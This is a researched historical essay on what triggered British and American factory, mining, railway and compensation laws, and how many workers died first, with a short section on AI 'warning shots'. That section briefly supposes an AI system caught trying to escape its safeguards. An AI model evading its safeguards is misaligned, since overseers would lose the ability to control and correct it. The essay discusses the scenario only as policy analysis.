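# What triggered industrial safety law, how many died first, and what that implies for AI warning shots

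## The laws, the dangers and the four explanations

Governments use industrial safety law to try to reduce deaths and injuries at work, and to decide who pays for the ones that still happen. Britain's Parliament made its first attempt in 1802, with an Act for pauper apprentices in cotton mills, as the former factory inspector David Eves recounts in *Two steps forward, one step back*. In the United States, Pennsylvania passed the first significant mine safety law in 1870, and Congress passed its first in 1891. Between 1911 and 1920, most American states also replaced their old rules on paying injured workers. Workers had died in each of these trades before legislators acted. Historians dispute why the laws came when they did.

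History News Network's *Why Miners Are Cynical About the Prospects for Reform* quotes a miners' saying: "Safety laws are written with the blood of miners." Joseph Main, then the chief American mine safety official, agreed in *MINER Act* (2011), calling it a sad truth that stronger mining laws seem to arrive only when miners die in large numbers. That order of events is mostly right for American coal mining, but the saying fits poorly elsewhere. The British Factory Act of 1833 followed a Royal Commission's report on children's working hours, and no explosion or fire prompted it. The economists Price Fishback and Shawn Kantor trace the American compensation laws mainly to lawsuits, unions and employers' worries about cost.

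Most of the evidence comes from three industries. In textile factories, the danger was moving machinery. Owners lost output when a machine stopped, so children crawled under running looms to clear waste, and some lost limbs or were killed. Coal miners faced explosions and falling roofs. Railway workers faced collisions and the everyday danger of coupling cars by hand.

An accident counts as a mine disaster in American statistics if it kills five or more people. Deaths in smaller accidents are routine deaths, and there were far more of them. Brnich and Kowalski-Trakofker, in *Underground Coal Mine Disasters 1900–2010*, count 11,606 miners killed in 513 underground coal disasters between 1900 and 2006. *Mining Disasters*, from the US Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), puts all coal mining deaths from 1900 to the late 1960s alone at more than 100,000. So fewer than one in eight of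 the miners killed died in disasters, the kind of accident people have in mind when they repeat the saying.

Legislators tried several kinds of remedy. Some laws limit who may work and for how long. The 1833 Act barred children under nine from the mills and limited those between nine and thirteen to nine hours a day. Other laws impose a duty to make equipment safe. The Factory Act of 1844 required mill owners to fence fly-wheels, hoists and transmission shafts, and later statutes imposed similar duties for railway brakes and couplings. Inspection laws set up an inspectorate, a permanent body of officials with power to enter workplaces, investigate accidents and report. In 1941, for example, Congress gave federal inspectors the right to enter coal mines. Compensation laws change who pays after an accident without regulating the workplace itself.

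One statute could combine several of these. The 1833 Act also created four factory inspectors, because hardly anyone had enforced the 1802 Act. Local magistrates, many of them mill owners, had chosen the people who were supposed to enforce it.

### One miner's claim

Compensation law replaced negligence liability, under which an injured worker could collect only after showing that the employer was at fault. Fishback and Kantor (2000) follow a real claim through that older system in *Framing the Issues*. In 1916 Jim Hurd was cutting and loading coal at the Roda No 2 mine in Virginia. He left his own working area to help another man move a tie for the coal-car tracks, and as he stooped, a piece of slate fell on him from the roof. He died soon afterwards, leaving a widow and infant children.

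The slate fell in an entryway, where the Stonega Coke and Coal Company was responsible for the roof, and its lawyers thought a court would probably find the company negligent. Stonega could still avoid liability, because employers had three defences. Under assumption of risk, it could argue that Hurd knew about roof falls when he took the job and that his wages already included extra pay for the danger. The other two defences could have applied if he had died in his own working area. If a workmate had failed to prop the roof there, the company could have used the fellow-servant defence and told the family to sue the workmate. If Hurd had propped it badly himself, that would have been contributory negligence, and the company would again have owed nothing.

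Two of these rules came from earlier English cases, contributory negligence from one in 1809 and the fellow-servant rule from one in 1837. Assumption of risk could be harsh. In *Lamson v. American Axe & Tool Co*, a Massachusetts case of 1900 in which Holmes wrote the court's opinion, the plaintiff painted hatchets and hung them on a rack to dry. He had complained to the superintendent that hatchets were more likely to fall from the new racks than from the old ones. One fell and hit him. He lost because he had stayed in the job knowing the danger. Witt calls the three defences the "unholy trinity" in *The Transformation of Work and the Law of Workplace Accidents, 1842-1910*.

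Few claims reached a verdict, but the defences determined how much employers paid to settle. Hurd's brother asked for $8,000, and after long negotiation Stonega paid $2,500. That was a good result by the standards of the time. Surveys in various states suggest that about half the families of workers who died in accidents received a payment from the employer, and that those who did typically got about a year's income. A lawyer usually took a quarter to a third of the payment.

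If Hurd had died in 1919, Virginia's new workers' compensation law would have applied. His family would have had to show only that the accident happened while he was working. They would have received $100 for the funeral and half his weekly earnings, up to $10 a week, for 300 weeks, or at most $3,100 in total. This was a modest improvement for a family with a strong case, and it ruled out a large court award because workers under these laws gave up the right to sue. Families who would otherwise have received nothing gained the most. Fishback and Kantor estimate that employers paid accident victims' families between one and a half and three times as much as before. Many employers still supported the change, which is hard to explain if safety law is something workers force on owners.

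### What each explanation predicts

Four explanations compete, and each implies something about timing that dates and records can contradict.

According to the disaster explanation, a law passes because one terrible accident, or a run of them, forces legislators to act. This implies that laws should follow soon after disasters and seldom appear in quiet years. To test this, a historian has to decide in advance how long a gap counts as "soon". Brnich and Kowalski-Trakofker, for instance, attribute the 1941 inspection law to the industry's high death rate and to a series of explosions that began in 1913. If a gap of twenty-eight years counts as "soon", no mining law could be evidence against the explanation.

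If organised labour drives the laws, they should come first where unions are strong. This can be tested in the United States, where dozens of state legislatures faced similar dangers and acted in different years. But unions may be strongest in the most dangerous trades, in which case the danger itself could be driving the laws. In Britain, labour could have influenced the early Acts, including the Act of 1833, only through campaigning and unrest. Trade unions were effectively illegal there until 1824, an Act of 1825 denied workers the right to strike, and ordinary workers did not have the vote.

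The liability-cost explanation is that employers come to want a law, or at least stop fighting it, when the existing system becomes expensive and unpredictable. If so, laws should follow rises in insurance premiums and lawsuits, and should come earliest where courts and legislatures have most weakened the three defences. The American trends are consistent with this. In *The Timing of Workers' Compensation's Enactment in the United States*, Fishback and Kantor (2000) find that seven states had laws limiting those defences outside the railroads in 1900, and twenty-three had them by 1911. Over the same years, the number of workplace accident cases in state supreme courts, excluding train accidents, more than tripled. But these are national trends, and many other things also rose in America during that period, so a better test is whether the states that legislated first were the ones where liability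 had changed most.

Anticipation is the hardest of the four explanations to test. On this view, officials, engineers or legislators see a danger coming and make a rule before it causes harm on a large scale, so the law should precede mass death. But when such a rule works, the deaths never happen, and a sceptic can always reply that they never would have. Borrowed laws can also be mistaken for anticipation. Germany introduced the first major accident insurance law in 1884 (Moses 2019, *Workplace Accidents, Occupational Illness and the Long Road to Workers' Compensation*), and American states took up the same general idea a generation later. A legislature that borrows a remedy from abroad may look far-sighted even when its own workers have already been dying for decades.

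The four explanations are not exclusive, and labour and liability costs are especially hard to separate. The pressure on legislatures to weaken employers' defences came largely from unions, and every success made the old system more expensive for employers. Fishback and Kantor quote the historian Robert Asher, who judged that union victories on liability law in New York "frightened employers" into considering compensation as the milder alternative. On his account, liability costs were the immediate cause and union pressure was the earlier one.

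### Triggers and longer causes

A trigger is the event or pressure without which a law would not have passed when it did. Longer-term causes, such as a growing industry, an organised workforce or a known remedy, made the law possible. The historian Tim Harris makes a similar distinction about the English civil war. If pressed for the literal cause of the outbreak of fighting, he would name Charles I's decision to raise his standard at Nottingham in August 1642. He adds that this explains little, because it leaves out why the king made that choice and why the situation was so volatile at the time.

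The same gap appears in mining. In November 1968 an explosion at Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners, and on 30 December 1969 President Nixon signed a much stronger federal coal mine law. The Johnson administration had already sent Congress a mine safety bill in the autumn of 1968, too late for it to act, and MSHA describes the explosion as winning "new converts" to a cause that already existed. Farmington is a good candidate for the trigger, but it cannot explain why there was already a bill, and the order of events alone doesn't show whether that bill would have passed in 1969 anyway.

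This is one reason to distrust the lists, common in official histories, that set disasters in one column and laws in the next. Another is that disasters were so frequent that a law could easily follow one by chance. MSHA counts 305 coal mine disasters in the United States between 1901 and 1925, or about one a month. If they had fallen at random through those years, a mining law passed on a randomly chosen day would have had about a 95% chance of coming within three months after a disaster. Counting only the worst accidents doesn't remove the problem, because the sixteen that Brnich and Kowalski-Trakofker single out for 1900 to 1909 fell in seven of the ten years.

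The lists also leave out the cases that could prove them wrong. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), the political scientist Barbara Geddes shows how badly this can mislead. Scholars had noticed that Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all grew fast while keeping their workers under tight control, and some concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. Geddes scored a much wider set of developing countries for repression, compared the scores with growth, and found that the relationship disappeared. Repression accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in growth, and more repression went with slightly slower growth. Slow-growing countries repressed their workers just as often, but nobody had been studying them. A list of disasters that led to laws has the same defect. To learn whether disasters cause laws, one also needs to look at the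 many disasters that led to no law and the laws that passed without a disaster.

### Why the record matters for AI

In writing on AI risk, a warning shot is an AI incident serious enough to alarm people but limited enough to leave time to act. Some writers include incidents that did no damage, such as an AI system caught trying to escape its safeguards, while others reserve the term for events with disastrous consequences, such as mass death. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* traces this use of the phrase to a 2019 article by the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

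People who expect a warning shot to bring good rules in time are relying on a belief about history. That belief is explicit in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), which says that governments have adapted to new technology after catastrophes, but that with AI this may be too late. The campaigner Holly Elmore, in *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* (2025), calls the hope for warning shots the AI safety version of "regulation is written in blood", and rejects both ideas. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists as an open question what past reactions to such events show about what leads to effective change.

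Factories, mines and railways are good cases to study because the same dangers recurred for decades under many different legislatures while officials counted the dead. We can therefore compare places that acted with places that did not, which a single accident doesn't allow. The comparison with AI is limited, because legislatures could still respond after even the worst mine explosions, and the people most worried about AI doubt that they could after the worst AI accident.

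## Dates and death counts: how many died before each law

How many people died before a safety law passed depends on where the counting starts, and that choice can make a legislature look prompt or negligent. The American law of 1941 that let federal inspectors into coal mines came sixteen months after an explosion at Bartley, West Virginia, killed 91 miners. Accidents had killed 12,528 people in American coal mining over the previous ten years, and about 60,000 since 1910, when Congress founded a Bureau of Mines to study the problem but gave it no power to inspect.

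This section uses three death counts. The disaster toll is the number of people who died in the accident that later accounts credit with prompting the law. The ten-year count is the number of accidental deaths in the industry in the ten calendar years before the year of the law. The count since warning runs from when officials had named the danger and a workable remedy existed until the law.

The disaster toll is roughly what newspapers and legislators saw, while the ten-year count shows how much harm the industry was doing. The count since warning comes closest to measuring the deaths caused by delay, but it depends on a judgment about when officials knew enough to act. It also overstates how many lives an earlier law could have saved, because no safety law has prevented every death.

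### The chronology

The ten-year counts for American mines in the table below are sums of the yearly deaths in MSHA's *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025*. The counts for British mines come from averages in E. Nelson Boyd's *Coal Mines Inspection* (1879) and cover 1851–60 and 1861–70, the nearest full decades. The last column covers only coal, the industry with the longest run of yearly figures. Lags are measured from the event in the second column unless the cell names another starting point.

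| Law | Event usually credited | Disaster toll | Lag | Coal deaths in previous ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory Act 1802 | No accident; treatment of pauper apprentices | | | |
| Factory Act 1833 | No accident; Royal Commission report, 1833 | | Same year | |
| Factory Act 1844 | No single accident; factory inspectors' reports | | 11 years from the founding of the inspectorate | |
| British mines 1842 | No accident; Royal Commission report, 1842 | | Same year | |
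| British mines 1850 | Darley Main explosion, January 1849 | 75 | 19 months | |
| British mines 1862 | Hartley colliery accident, January 1862 | 204 | Same year | 10,018 |
| British mines 1872 | Oaks explosion, December 1866 | 361 | 5 years 8 months | 10,626 |
| British railways 1840 | No single accident | | | |
| British railways 1889 | Armagh collision, June 1889 | About 80 | Under 3 months | |
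| US Safety Appliance Act 1893 | No single accident; coupling and braking deaths | | 20 years from the patent on a practical automatic coupler | |
| First lasting state compensation laws, 1911 | No single accident; cost of liability | | 27 years from Germany's law | |
| US mines 1910 | Monongah explosion, December 1907 | 362 | 2 years 5 months | 21,407 |
| US mines 1941 | Bartley explosion, January 1940 | 91 | 16 months | 12,528 |
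| US mines 1952 | West Frankfort explosion, December 1951 | 119 | 7 months | 10,426 |
| US mines 1969 | Farmington explosion, November 1968 | 78 | 13 months | 2,752 |
| US mines 1977 | Scotia explosions, March 1976 | 26 | 20 months | 1,894 |
| US mines 2006 | Sago explosion, January 2006 | 12 | 5 months | 322 |

Seven of the seventeen rows have no disaster in them at all. Of the ten that do, nine concern coal.

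Some laws can be tied to a particular disaster more firmly than others. MSHA says Monongah "impelled" Congress to create the Bureau of Mines. The link between the Oaks explosion and the Act of 1872 is much looser, since miners were already agitating for a new law and a Commons committee had been at work since 1864. For the Acts of 1977 and 1850, the lag depends on which disaster is treated as the trigger. MSHA's *Mine Disaster*, an anniversary page about Farmington, presents that explosion as the catalyst for the Acts of both 1969 and 1977, which makes the lag for the 1977 Act nine years. Measured from Scotia, the nearest large disaster, it is twenty months. The Act of 1850 came nineteen months after Darley Main, but almost six years after the Haswell explosion of September 1844, which killed 95 and after which miners demanded government inspectors.

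The short lags in the early American rows are weak evidence that disasters triggered the laws, because coal disasters were then so frequent that almost any law would have followed one closely. Disasters later became rarer. MSHA counts only eighteen coal disasters from 1976 to 2010, so a law passed on a random day in those years had roughly a one-in-five chance of coming as soon after a disaster as the 2006 Act came after Sago. This doesn't prove that Sago triggered the Act, but coincidence is a less plausible explanation there than in 1910.

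No fixed number of deaths seems to make a legislature act. The disasters that preceded American mine laws ranged from Monongah, which killed 362 people, to Sago, which killed 12. Total mining deaths over the preceding ten years fell from 21,407 to 322. Part of that fall reflects a smaller workforce, but the risk to each miner also fell, from about 3.6 deaths a year per thousand miners in 1900–09 to 2.3 in the 1930s and 0.3 in the decade before Sago. A dozen deaths may have been enough in 2006 because they stood out. Monongah's toll was about a sixth of all American coal mining deaths the year before, while Sago's was about half.

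### American coal, 1910 to 1941

A count of deaths after warning could reasonably start with the founding of the Bureau of Mines. MSHA's *Legislative History of U.S. Mine Safety and Health* explains that Congress founded the Bureau after a decade in which coal deaths "exceeded 2,000 annually" and limited it to research and investigation. (Deaths averaged more than 2,000 a year over that decade but passed 2,000 in only five of the ten years.) Government inspection was already an established remedy by then, as Britain had been sending inspectors into coal mines for sixty years.

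Adding up the complete calendar years between the two laws gives:

- 1911–1920: 2,656 + 2,419 + 2,785 + 2,454 + 2,269 + 2,226 + 2,696 + 2,580 + 2,323 + 2,272 = 24,680
- 1921–1930: 1,995 + 1,984 + 2,462 + 2,402 + 2,518 + 2,234 + 2,231 + 2,176 + 2,187 + 2,063 = 22,252
- 1931–1940: 1,463 + 1,207 + 1,064 + 1,226 + 1,242 + 1,342 + 1,413 + 1,105 + 1,078 + 1,388 = 12,528

The total is 59,460 deaths. Including all of 1910 and 1941 would add 2,821 and 1,266 deaths, for a total of 63,547. Each law passed partway through its year, so the true figure lies between these two totals.

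These 60,000 people died while the federal government could study coal mines but could not enter one without permission. The 1941 law would not necessarily have saved them, because states had their own mine laws and inspectors throughout, and the 1941 law set no safety standards. After it passed, deaths rose to 1,471 in 1942 and were 1,451 in 1943.

The decade subtotals are also evidence against the idea that Congress responds to the number of dead. Yearly deaths averaged about 2,200 in the 1920s and 1,250 in the 1930s, a drop of more than 40%. If the number of deaths had driven legislation, Congress should have given inspectors the right of entry by 1930, but it did so only after this drop.

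The delay is longer if a law counts as a remedy only when it fines operators for violations. The 1952 Act imposed mandatory standards and let inspectors order miners out of imminent danger, but it didn't fine operators who broke a safety standard. Congress introduced fines for all violations in 1969. Accidents killed 77,013 people in American coal mining from 1911 to 1968, between the founding of the Bureau and the introduction of these fines.

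### British coal, 1835 to 1850

Deaths in Britain before 1850 cannot be added up this way, because nobody was keeping the figures. In 1835 a House of Commons select committee on mine accidents asked the coal districts for returns of deaths, but many counties sent nothing. The committee counted 954 deaths in twenty-five years, a total that Boyd calls "palpably below the real numbers". He was right, because when inspectors began counting in 1851, they found more deaths in that one year than the committee had found in all twenty-five. Boyd gives the 1851 total as 1,062 in one chapter and 984 in another.

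An estimate for the fifteen years between the committee and the Act of 1850 therefore needs a yearly figure from another source. The size of the workforce gives a low one. Turner and Blackie, in *Disability and Work in the Coal Economy* (2018), report that about 2,340 women and girls worked at Scottish mines in the early 1840s. By their figures, this was about 40 per cent of all the women and girls in British coal mining, who in turn made up about 4 per cent of the total workforce. That implies roughly 146,000 mineworkers. They also cite the historian P. E. H. Hair's estimate that accidents killed 4.5 to 5 of every thousand miners in 1850. At the lower rate, about 660 of the 146,000 would have died each year. A high figure comes from assuming that every year was as deadly as 1851, using the larger count of deaths for that year.

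- Low: 660 × 15 = 9,900
- High: 1,062 × 15 = 15,930

An estimated 10,000 to 16,000 British miners died in accidents between the committee's report and the first inspectors. The true number is probably nearer the lower end, because the industry was growing and employed far fewer people in 1835 than in 1851. Some figures quoted at the time were much higher. According to Hansard, an MP named Wyld told the Commons in August 1850 that bad ventilation alone killed more than 2,000 miners a year. That is about double the annual total the inspectors soon found for all causes. Their early returns were incomplete, but are unlikely to have missed half the deaths.

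The count could arguably start later than 1835. The committee that year named the danger and thought owners in some mines should be compelled to use safety lamps, but it decided that no general rule could suit every mine and didn't recommend inspection. A local committee in South Shields recommended inspection in 1842, and pointed out that governments on the Continent had long inspected their mines with good results. If we count from 1842, about 5,300 to 8,500 people died in the eight years before the law. In the same 1850 debate, Disraeli objected that the inspection bill was "hasty and ill-considered legislation".

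### Disasters and routine deaths

Disasters killed a minority of these people. Brnich and Kowalski-Trakofker's count of underground disaster deaths from 1900 to 2006 equals 11 per cent of the 104,625 deaths in MSHA's yearly table for the same period.

Large-scale accidents caused a higher share of deaths in the worst years for explosions. Fishback's *Underground accidents in the bituminous coal industry* separates large-scale accidents from small ones for every year from 1906 to 1930. The large ones killed 6,968 of the 43,380 people who died, or 16 per cent. The yearly share ranged from 38 per cent in 1907, the year of Monongah and seventeen other coal disasters, to 2 per cent in 1921.

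The death rate from small accidents hardly tracked deaths in large ones. In 1907 small accidents killed about 16.5 miners for every ten million hours worked. In 1921, when only 29 miners died in large accidents, the rate for small ones was 19.3, and by 1930 it was 20.4. Small accidents, such as roof falls and runaway coal cars, were thus somewhat more dangerous to miners in 1921 than in 1907, although judging by the headlines, mining would have seemed much safer.

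The split in Britain was nearly the same. In the 1850s, by Boyd's figures, falls of roof and stone caused about 38 per cent of mining deaths and explosions 24 per cent. Another 21 per cent happened in the shafts, where miners spent only a few minutes of each shift. The explosions in his list that killed six or more people account for about 1,150 deaths in the decade. With the 114 killed in the Cymmer explosion of 1856, the total is about an eighth of the 10,018 miners who died. Roughly half of all explosion deaths came from blasts too small to make the list.

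People in the trade had long known this. In 1813 John Buddle, then the leading colliery manager in the north of England, wrote that ordinary accidents did more harm in his district than explosions. By 1870 it was common knowledge in Parliament too, where Hansard records a speaker attributing 400 deaths to falls and 200 to explosions. Legislators who concentrated on explosions had information about the other causes of death.

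Owners could be hard to interest in routine dangers. An article from one of Charles Dickens's magazines, reproduced by Dickens Journals Online, describes an inventor who offered to demonstrate a device for stopping runaway cages, the lifts that carried miners up and down the shaft. He did so in Birmingham during a meeting of the British Association, the national scientific society. People of almost every profession came to see it, but no coal owners or mine managers did.

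### Deaths nobody counted

The surviving death counts are lowest where the state did least, which distorts any comparison of deaths before and after a law. No one can say how many people died in British textile mills before the Acts of 1802, 1833 and 1844, because mill owners had no general duty to report accidents until the 1844 Act. The cells beside the Factory Acts are therefore empty for lack of records, which doesn't show that the mills were safe.

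In the coalfields of the early nineteenth century, owners commonly buried dead miners without an inquest. Boyd describes colliery owners who disliked or dreaded any inquiry into how they ran their pits. After the Felling explosion of 1812, a society formed in Sunderland and complained to the magistrates. Inquests became frequent, though not universal, only after a judge took the matter up in 1814. The 1835 committee called for proper accident statistics, but no law followed to require them, and the deaths that were recorded were mostly those reported in newspapers. Spartacus Educational's *The Coal Industry in the 19th Century (Classroom Activity)* quotes John Sykes's count, taken from press reports, of 910 mining deaths in north-east England alone between 1800 and 1829. That is nearly as many as the committee found for the whole country over twenty-five years.

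Records like these overstate the share of deaths caused by disasters. The explosions that Boyd lists from 1836 to 1848 killed about 540 people. He warns that the list is incomplete, and it would be easy to double it, but even then it would include only a small part of the 10,000 or more miners who died between 1835 and 1850. The other deaths left so little trace that a historian working from the documents could reasonably but wrongly conclude that explosions caused most of the deaths.

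Officials began counting deaths when inspection began, but only in the trades inspected. The Act of 1850 required coal owners to report fatal accidents to the Home Secretary and fined those who didn't. According to *British Mining No.57*, inspectors' duties were extended to ironstone mines in 1860, other metal mines in 1872 and slate mines in 1882. A trade could therefore appear to become deadly in the year inspection began, even if just as many workers had been dying in it before.

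Non-fatal injuries were harder still to count, and officials could not agree on what made one serious. One estimate for south Wales in the early 1840s put disabling accidents at twice the rate of fatal ones. The miner and later MP Thomas Burt, quoted in Turner and Blackie, remembered the crutches, "empty jacket sleeves" and wooden legs at the Durham pit where he worked as a boy in the 1850s. By the 1890s the figures were good enough to show the scale. Benson (1973), in *The Compensation of English Coal-Miners and Their Dependants for Industrial Accidents, 1860-1897*, found that England lost about 1.8 million working days to non-fatal pit accidents in 1896, compared with about a million lost to strikes and lockouts in mining and quarrying across the whole of Britain and Ireland.

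Deaths from disease are the largest gap in the counts throughout the period. A government commissioner who toured the British coalfields in 1849 reported that illness caused by bad air destroyed more lives than explosions did, but he had no figures. A Pembrokeshire doctor told another inquiry in 1841 that colliers there lived to about forty on average, and that a mining population of nearly 1,500 included fewer than six colliers aged sixty. Such evidence cannot yield an annual total. MSHA's table for American coal counts only fatal accidents, so it leaves out miners who died of black lung, the disease caused by years of breathing coal dust.

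## Inspectors' reports and parliamentary papers: the British Factory Acts

Disease first brought officials into the cotton mills, though the death counts mostly miss it. In 1784 a fever broke out at the cotton works in Radcliffe, Lancashire, and the county's magistrates asked Thomas Percival and other Manchester doctors to investigate. The doctors could not tell how the fever had begun, but they concluded that crowding and overwork had helped it spread. They recommended a longer midday break and an earlier finish, especially for workers under fourteen. The magistrates resolved to stop approving apprenticeships for pauper children in mills that worked them at night or for more than ten hours a day. According to Hutchins and Harrison's *A History of Factory Legislation* (1911), this seems to be the first attempt by any public body to limit children's hours.

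More epidemics followed, and in January 1796 the doctors, now calling themselves the Manchester Board of Health, proposed asking Parliament for general laws on factories. They acted partly to protect themselves. One of them, John Ferriar, warned that the safety of the rich depended on how well the poor lived. Unlike machine injuries, a fever that started in a mill could spread to anyone in Manchester.

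Sir Robert Peel, a mill owner with about a thousand apprentices and father of the later prime minister, carried the first Factory Act in 1802. He explained that he had found gross mismanagement in his factories, had no time to correct it, and so got an Act of Parliament to do it. According to Hansard, his son told the Commons in 1818 that the bill had followed magistrates' complaints in 1784 and 1796 about works in which the elder Peel had an interest. The Act came eighteen years after the first of those complaints. Hutchins and Harrison also point to cruelty cases such as the 1801 trial of a man named Jouvaux, who kept sixteen apprentices at embroidery with two beds between them.

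The bill met little opposition because MPs saw it as a matter of poor relief. Parish officers had placed these children in the mills, so Parliament accepted some responsibility for them. The bill limited apprentices to twelve hours of work a day and phased out their night work. One MP suggested covering all factory workers, but others objected that this would interfere with free labour.

### Colne Bridge and the Act of 1819

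The 1802 Act failed partly because local visitors enforced it weakly, but more because steam power changed who worked in the mills. Some magistrates did inspect, though not very expertly. One reported sixteen apprentices in a bedroom he thought fit for eight, but he had not measured it. In some districts nobody had heard of the Act. The early mills stood beside remote streams, where labour was scarce and owners needed apprentices. Steam let owners build in towns and hire local children, who lived with their parents and fell outside the limit on hours. By 1818 even George Philips, an MP who opposed further regulation, called the Act "completely a dead letter".

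Peel tried again in 1815, at the urging of the mill owner Robert Owen. Owen's draft covered all textile mills, set a minimum age of ten and provided for paid inspectors. The Act that passed in 1819 covered only cotton mills, set the minimum age at nine, limited those under sixteen to twelve hours a day and again left enforcement to the magistrates.

The night fire of 14 February 1818 at a cotton mill in Colne Bridge, near Huddersfield, is the strongest candidate for a single accident that led to an early Factory Act. The memorial described in Historic England's *Monument to victims of a mill fire at Colne Bridge* commemorates seventeen girls aged between 9 and 18. Peel introduced a new bill five days after the fire. The Insurance Museum's *Significant Fires in the Industrial Revolution* quotes him as wanting to prevent a repetition of Colne Bridge and mentions the 1819 Act next.

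The debates make the connection between the fire and the Act look much weaker, because Peel already had a bill and the fire gave him an argument for it. A committee had taken evidence on his proposals in 1816, and his son said that only illness had kept his father from bringing in a bill in 1817. Hansard shows that on 16 February, two days after the fire, the Commons received a petition from Manchester mill owners against reopening the inquiry, so the two sides were probably organising before the fire. Peel is not reported as mentioning the fire when he introduced the bill. At the second reading four days later, Hansard reports that he spoke of "fourteen poor children" burnt at night in a cotton factory, but said the bill's principle was exactly that of 1815. The Act came more than sixteen months after the fire and dealt with ages and hours. An amendment soon afterwards let mills make up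 lost time at night, which would be odd if the law had been written in response to children dying on a night shift.

### The ten hours campaign and the first inspectors

Parliament kept adjusting the system without making it work. In 1825 it barred mill owners and their fathers and sons from hearing cases as magistrates, and in 1831 it barred their brothers too. It offered informers half the fine. But only the workers could see what went on inside a mill, and anyone who testified against an employer could expect to find no other work in the district. Many workers also had their own reasons to keep quiet. In seventy Lancashire mills, adult workers rather than the owners employed about half of those under eighteen. A spinner with three piecers, the children who joined broken threads, might send them out one at a time, so that two did the work of three and he could run his machine for another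 hour or more.

In September 1830 Richard Oastler, a Tory land steward, wrote to the *Leeds Mercury* comparing the treatment of Yorkshire's factory children to slavery. Workers' groups called Short Time Committees took up his demand for a ten-hour day. The Tory MP Michael Sadler introduced a bill and chaired a committee that heard 89 witnesses. After he lost his seat, Lord Ashley, later Earl of Shaftesbury, took over. Manufacturers, unhappy with Sadler's evidence, asked for a royal commission and won the vote by one (Raw, 2013, *Compassion Without Compensation*).

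The commissioners, whom the campaigners had expected to side with the owners, reported within about two months that children commonly worked as long as adults, that the existing law was "almost entirely inoperative" and that Parliament should act. They also recommended government inspectors. Manufacturers had suggested the idea, and the commissioners noted that it came chiefly from those who wanted other mills to cut their hours to match their own. Ashley preferred heavier fines, with prison for a third offence, and Oastler had called for flogging. Neither man's penalties would have helped much while convictions still depended on workers informing on their employers.

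The commissioners wanted inspectors to be able to order dangerous machinery fenced, and Ashley wanted employers tried for manslaughter when their neglect of fencing killed someone. The government saw no need to protect adult workers and, as Raw explains, left out Ashley's safety proposals. The Act of 1833 therefore created inspectors but gave them no rules about machinery to enforce.

The four inspectors were Leonard Horner, Thomas Howell, Robert Rickards and Robert Saunders. Eves reports that they were responsible for just over three thousand factories between them and travelled mostly on horseback or by carriage. Rickards, who covered most of northern England and Scotland, died of overwork within three years. In 1838 the inspectorate brought 868 cases against 397 employers. Both mill owners and some Short Time activists demanded Horner's dismissal, the owners because they thought he enforced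 the law too keenly and the activists because they thought he did too little.

The inspectors' reports explained how employers got round the law. The 1833 Act let those between thirteen and eighteen work twelve hours a day, at any time between half past five in the morning and half past eight at night. Some owners staggered breaks so that the workers were never all in the room together. An inspector who found a child at work late in the evening could not easily show that she hadn't rested earlier. Horner proposed a simpler test, which counted the day from when any young person started work, and Parliament put a version of it into the 1844 Act.

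### How fencing became law

In a mill, one steam engine or water wheel turned shafts that ran through the building, often near the ceiling, and straps from the shafts drove the machines. A shaft could catch a sleeve or an apron and wind the wearer in before anyone could stop it. Robert Blincoe, a former parish apprentice, described this happening to ten-year-old Mary Richards at a Nottinghamshire mill in about 1800. A shaft a foot above the floor caught her apron and whirled her round until her body jammed the machinery. She survived and returned to the mill on crutches. Blincoe's memoir was published in 1828, sixteen years before any Act required owners to fence a shaft.

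Ashley obtained a new committee on the factory laws in 1840, and the inspectors gave evidence about accidents they had come across in seven years of visiting mills. They pointed out that women and girls were especially likely to be caught in machinery because of their clothing. The committee recommended fencing machinery, and compensation where an owner had negligently left a machine uncovered. Ashley also paid for at least one injured child's lawsuit, and sent William Dodd, a disabled former mill worker, round the manufacturing towns to collect cases. Dodd heard of lost fingers, arms and eyes, nearly all from accidents that hurt one person.

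Hutchins and Harrison credit the inspectors with the most important sections of the 1844 Act. The Act banned children, young persons and women from cleaning machinery in motion. It required fencing around all "mill-gearing", the shafts, wheels and pulleys between the engine and the machines. If an injury kept someone from returning to work by nine o'clock the next morning, the owner had to report it to a surgeon, who investigated and informed the inspector. UK Parliament's *Later factory legislation* describes the Act as in effect Britain's first health and safety act.

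None of these histories credits the Act to a particular accident. Officials had recommended a power to order fencing in 1833, so the remedy was known eleven years before the Act. During those years, inspectors appointed to check children's hours gathered the evidence for a safety law. The historian Oliver MacDonagh later built this sequence into a general model of how government grows.

Compensation under the Act was meagre. The Home Secretary had to approve each claim and approved few. In 1846 the government's lawyers advised that a family could recover nothing under the relevant section if the victim had died instantly.

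### The fencing dispute of 1854 to 1856

For nine years the inspectors enforced only part of the fencing duty, because owners had persuaded them that no one could reach a horizontal shaft more than seven feet from the floor. But workers climbed up to oil the shafts, whitewash ceilings and replace straps, and shafts close to the ceiling kept killing them. Lord Palmerston, then Home Secretary, told the inspectors that many of these accidents were due to their own neglect. On 31 January 1854 they announced that they would require owners to fence every shaft, however high.

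A deputation of owners met Palmerston in March, and he suspended the order in favour of milder precautions. Accidents did not fall, and in January 1855 the Home Office told the inspectors to enforce the law. Owners formed an association against it, charging members a shilling for each horsepower of machinery they ran. By April it had become the National Association of Factory Occupiers, which undertook to pay its members' fines and damages, so an owner who left a shaft unfenced might pay no fine himself.

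Charles Dickens read the accident statistics and asked for an article on them for his weekly magazine, *Household Words*. Henry Morley wrote several. His *Fencing with Humanity* (1855) gave the inspectors' figures for one half-year, in which 21 of more than two thousand accidents were fatal. Another 150 people lost part of the right hand, 132 lost part of the left, 28 lost an arm or leg, and 250 broke bones. A further 1,272 had cuts, tears and bruises that were painful but not dangerous. Morley put the penalty for a death at £20.

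The owners said that casing the shafts in wood would be worse than leaving them bare, because cotton dust would collect inside and burn like gunpowder. Howell tested this at a mill in Hyde that had already cased several hundred feet of shafting. He had workmen take down a length of casing that had been up for more than six months, and found it as clean inside as when it was new.

The writer Harriet Martineau took the owners' side in a pamphlet for which their association paid her 100 guineas. She argued that the common law gave workers enough protection and that the fencing rules were impracticable. She put the deaths at about a dozen a year, while Morley put them at about forty. Both figures came from the inspectors' reports, but Martineau counted only deaths on the shafts, and Morley counted deaths from all the machinery in the mills. Her narrower count had some justification, since the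 dispute had started over high shafts, but it left out the many people whom shafts had maimed.

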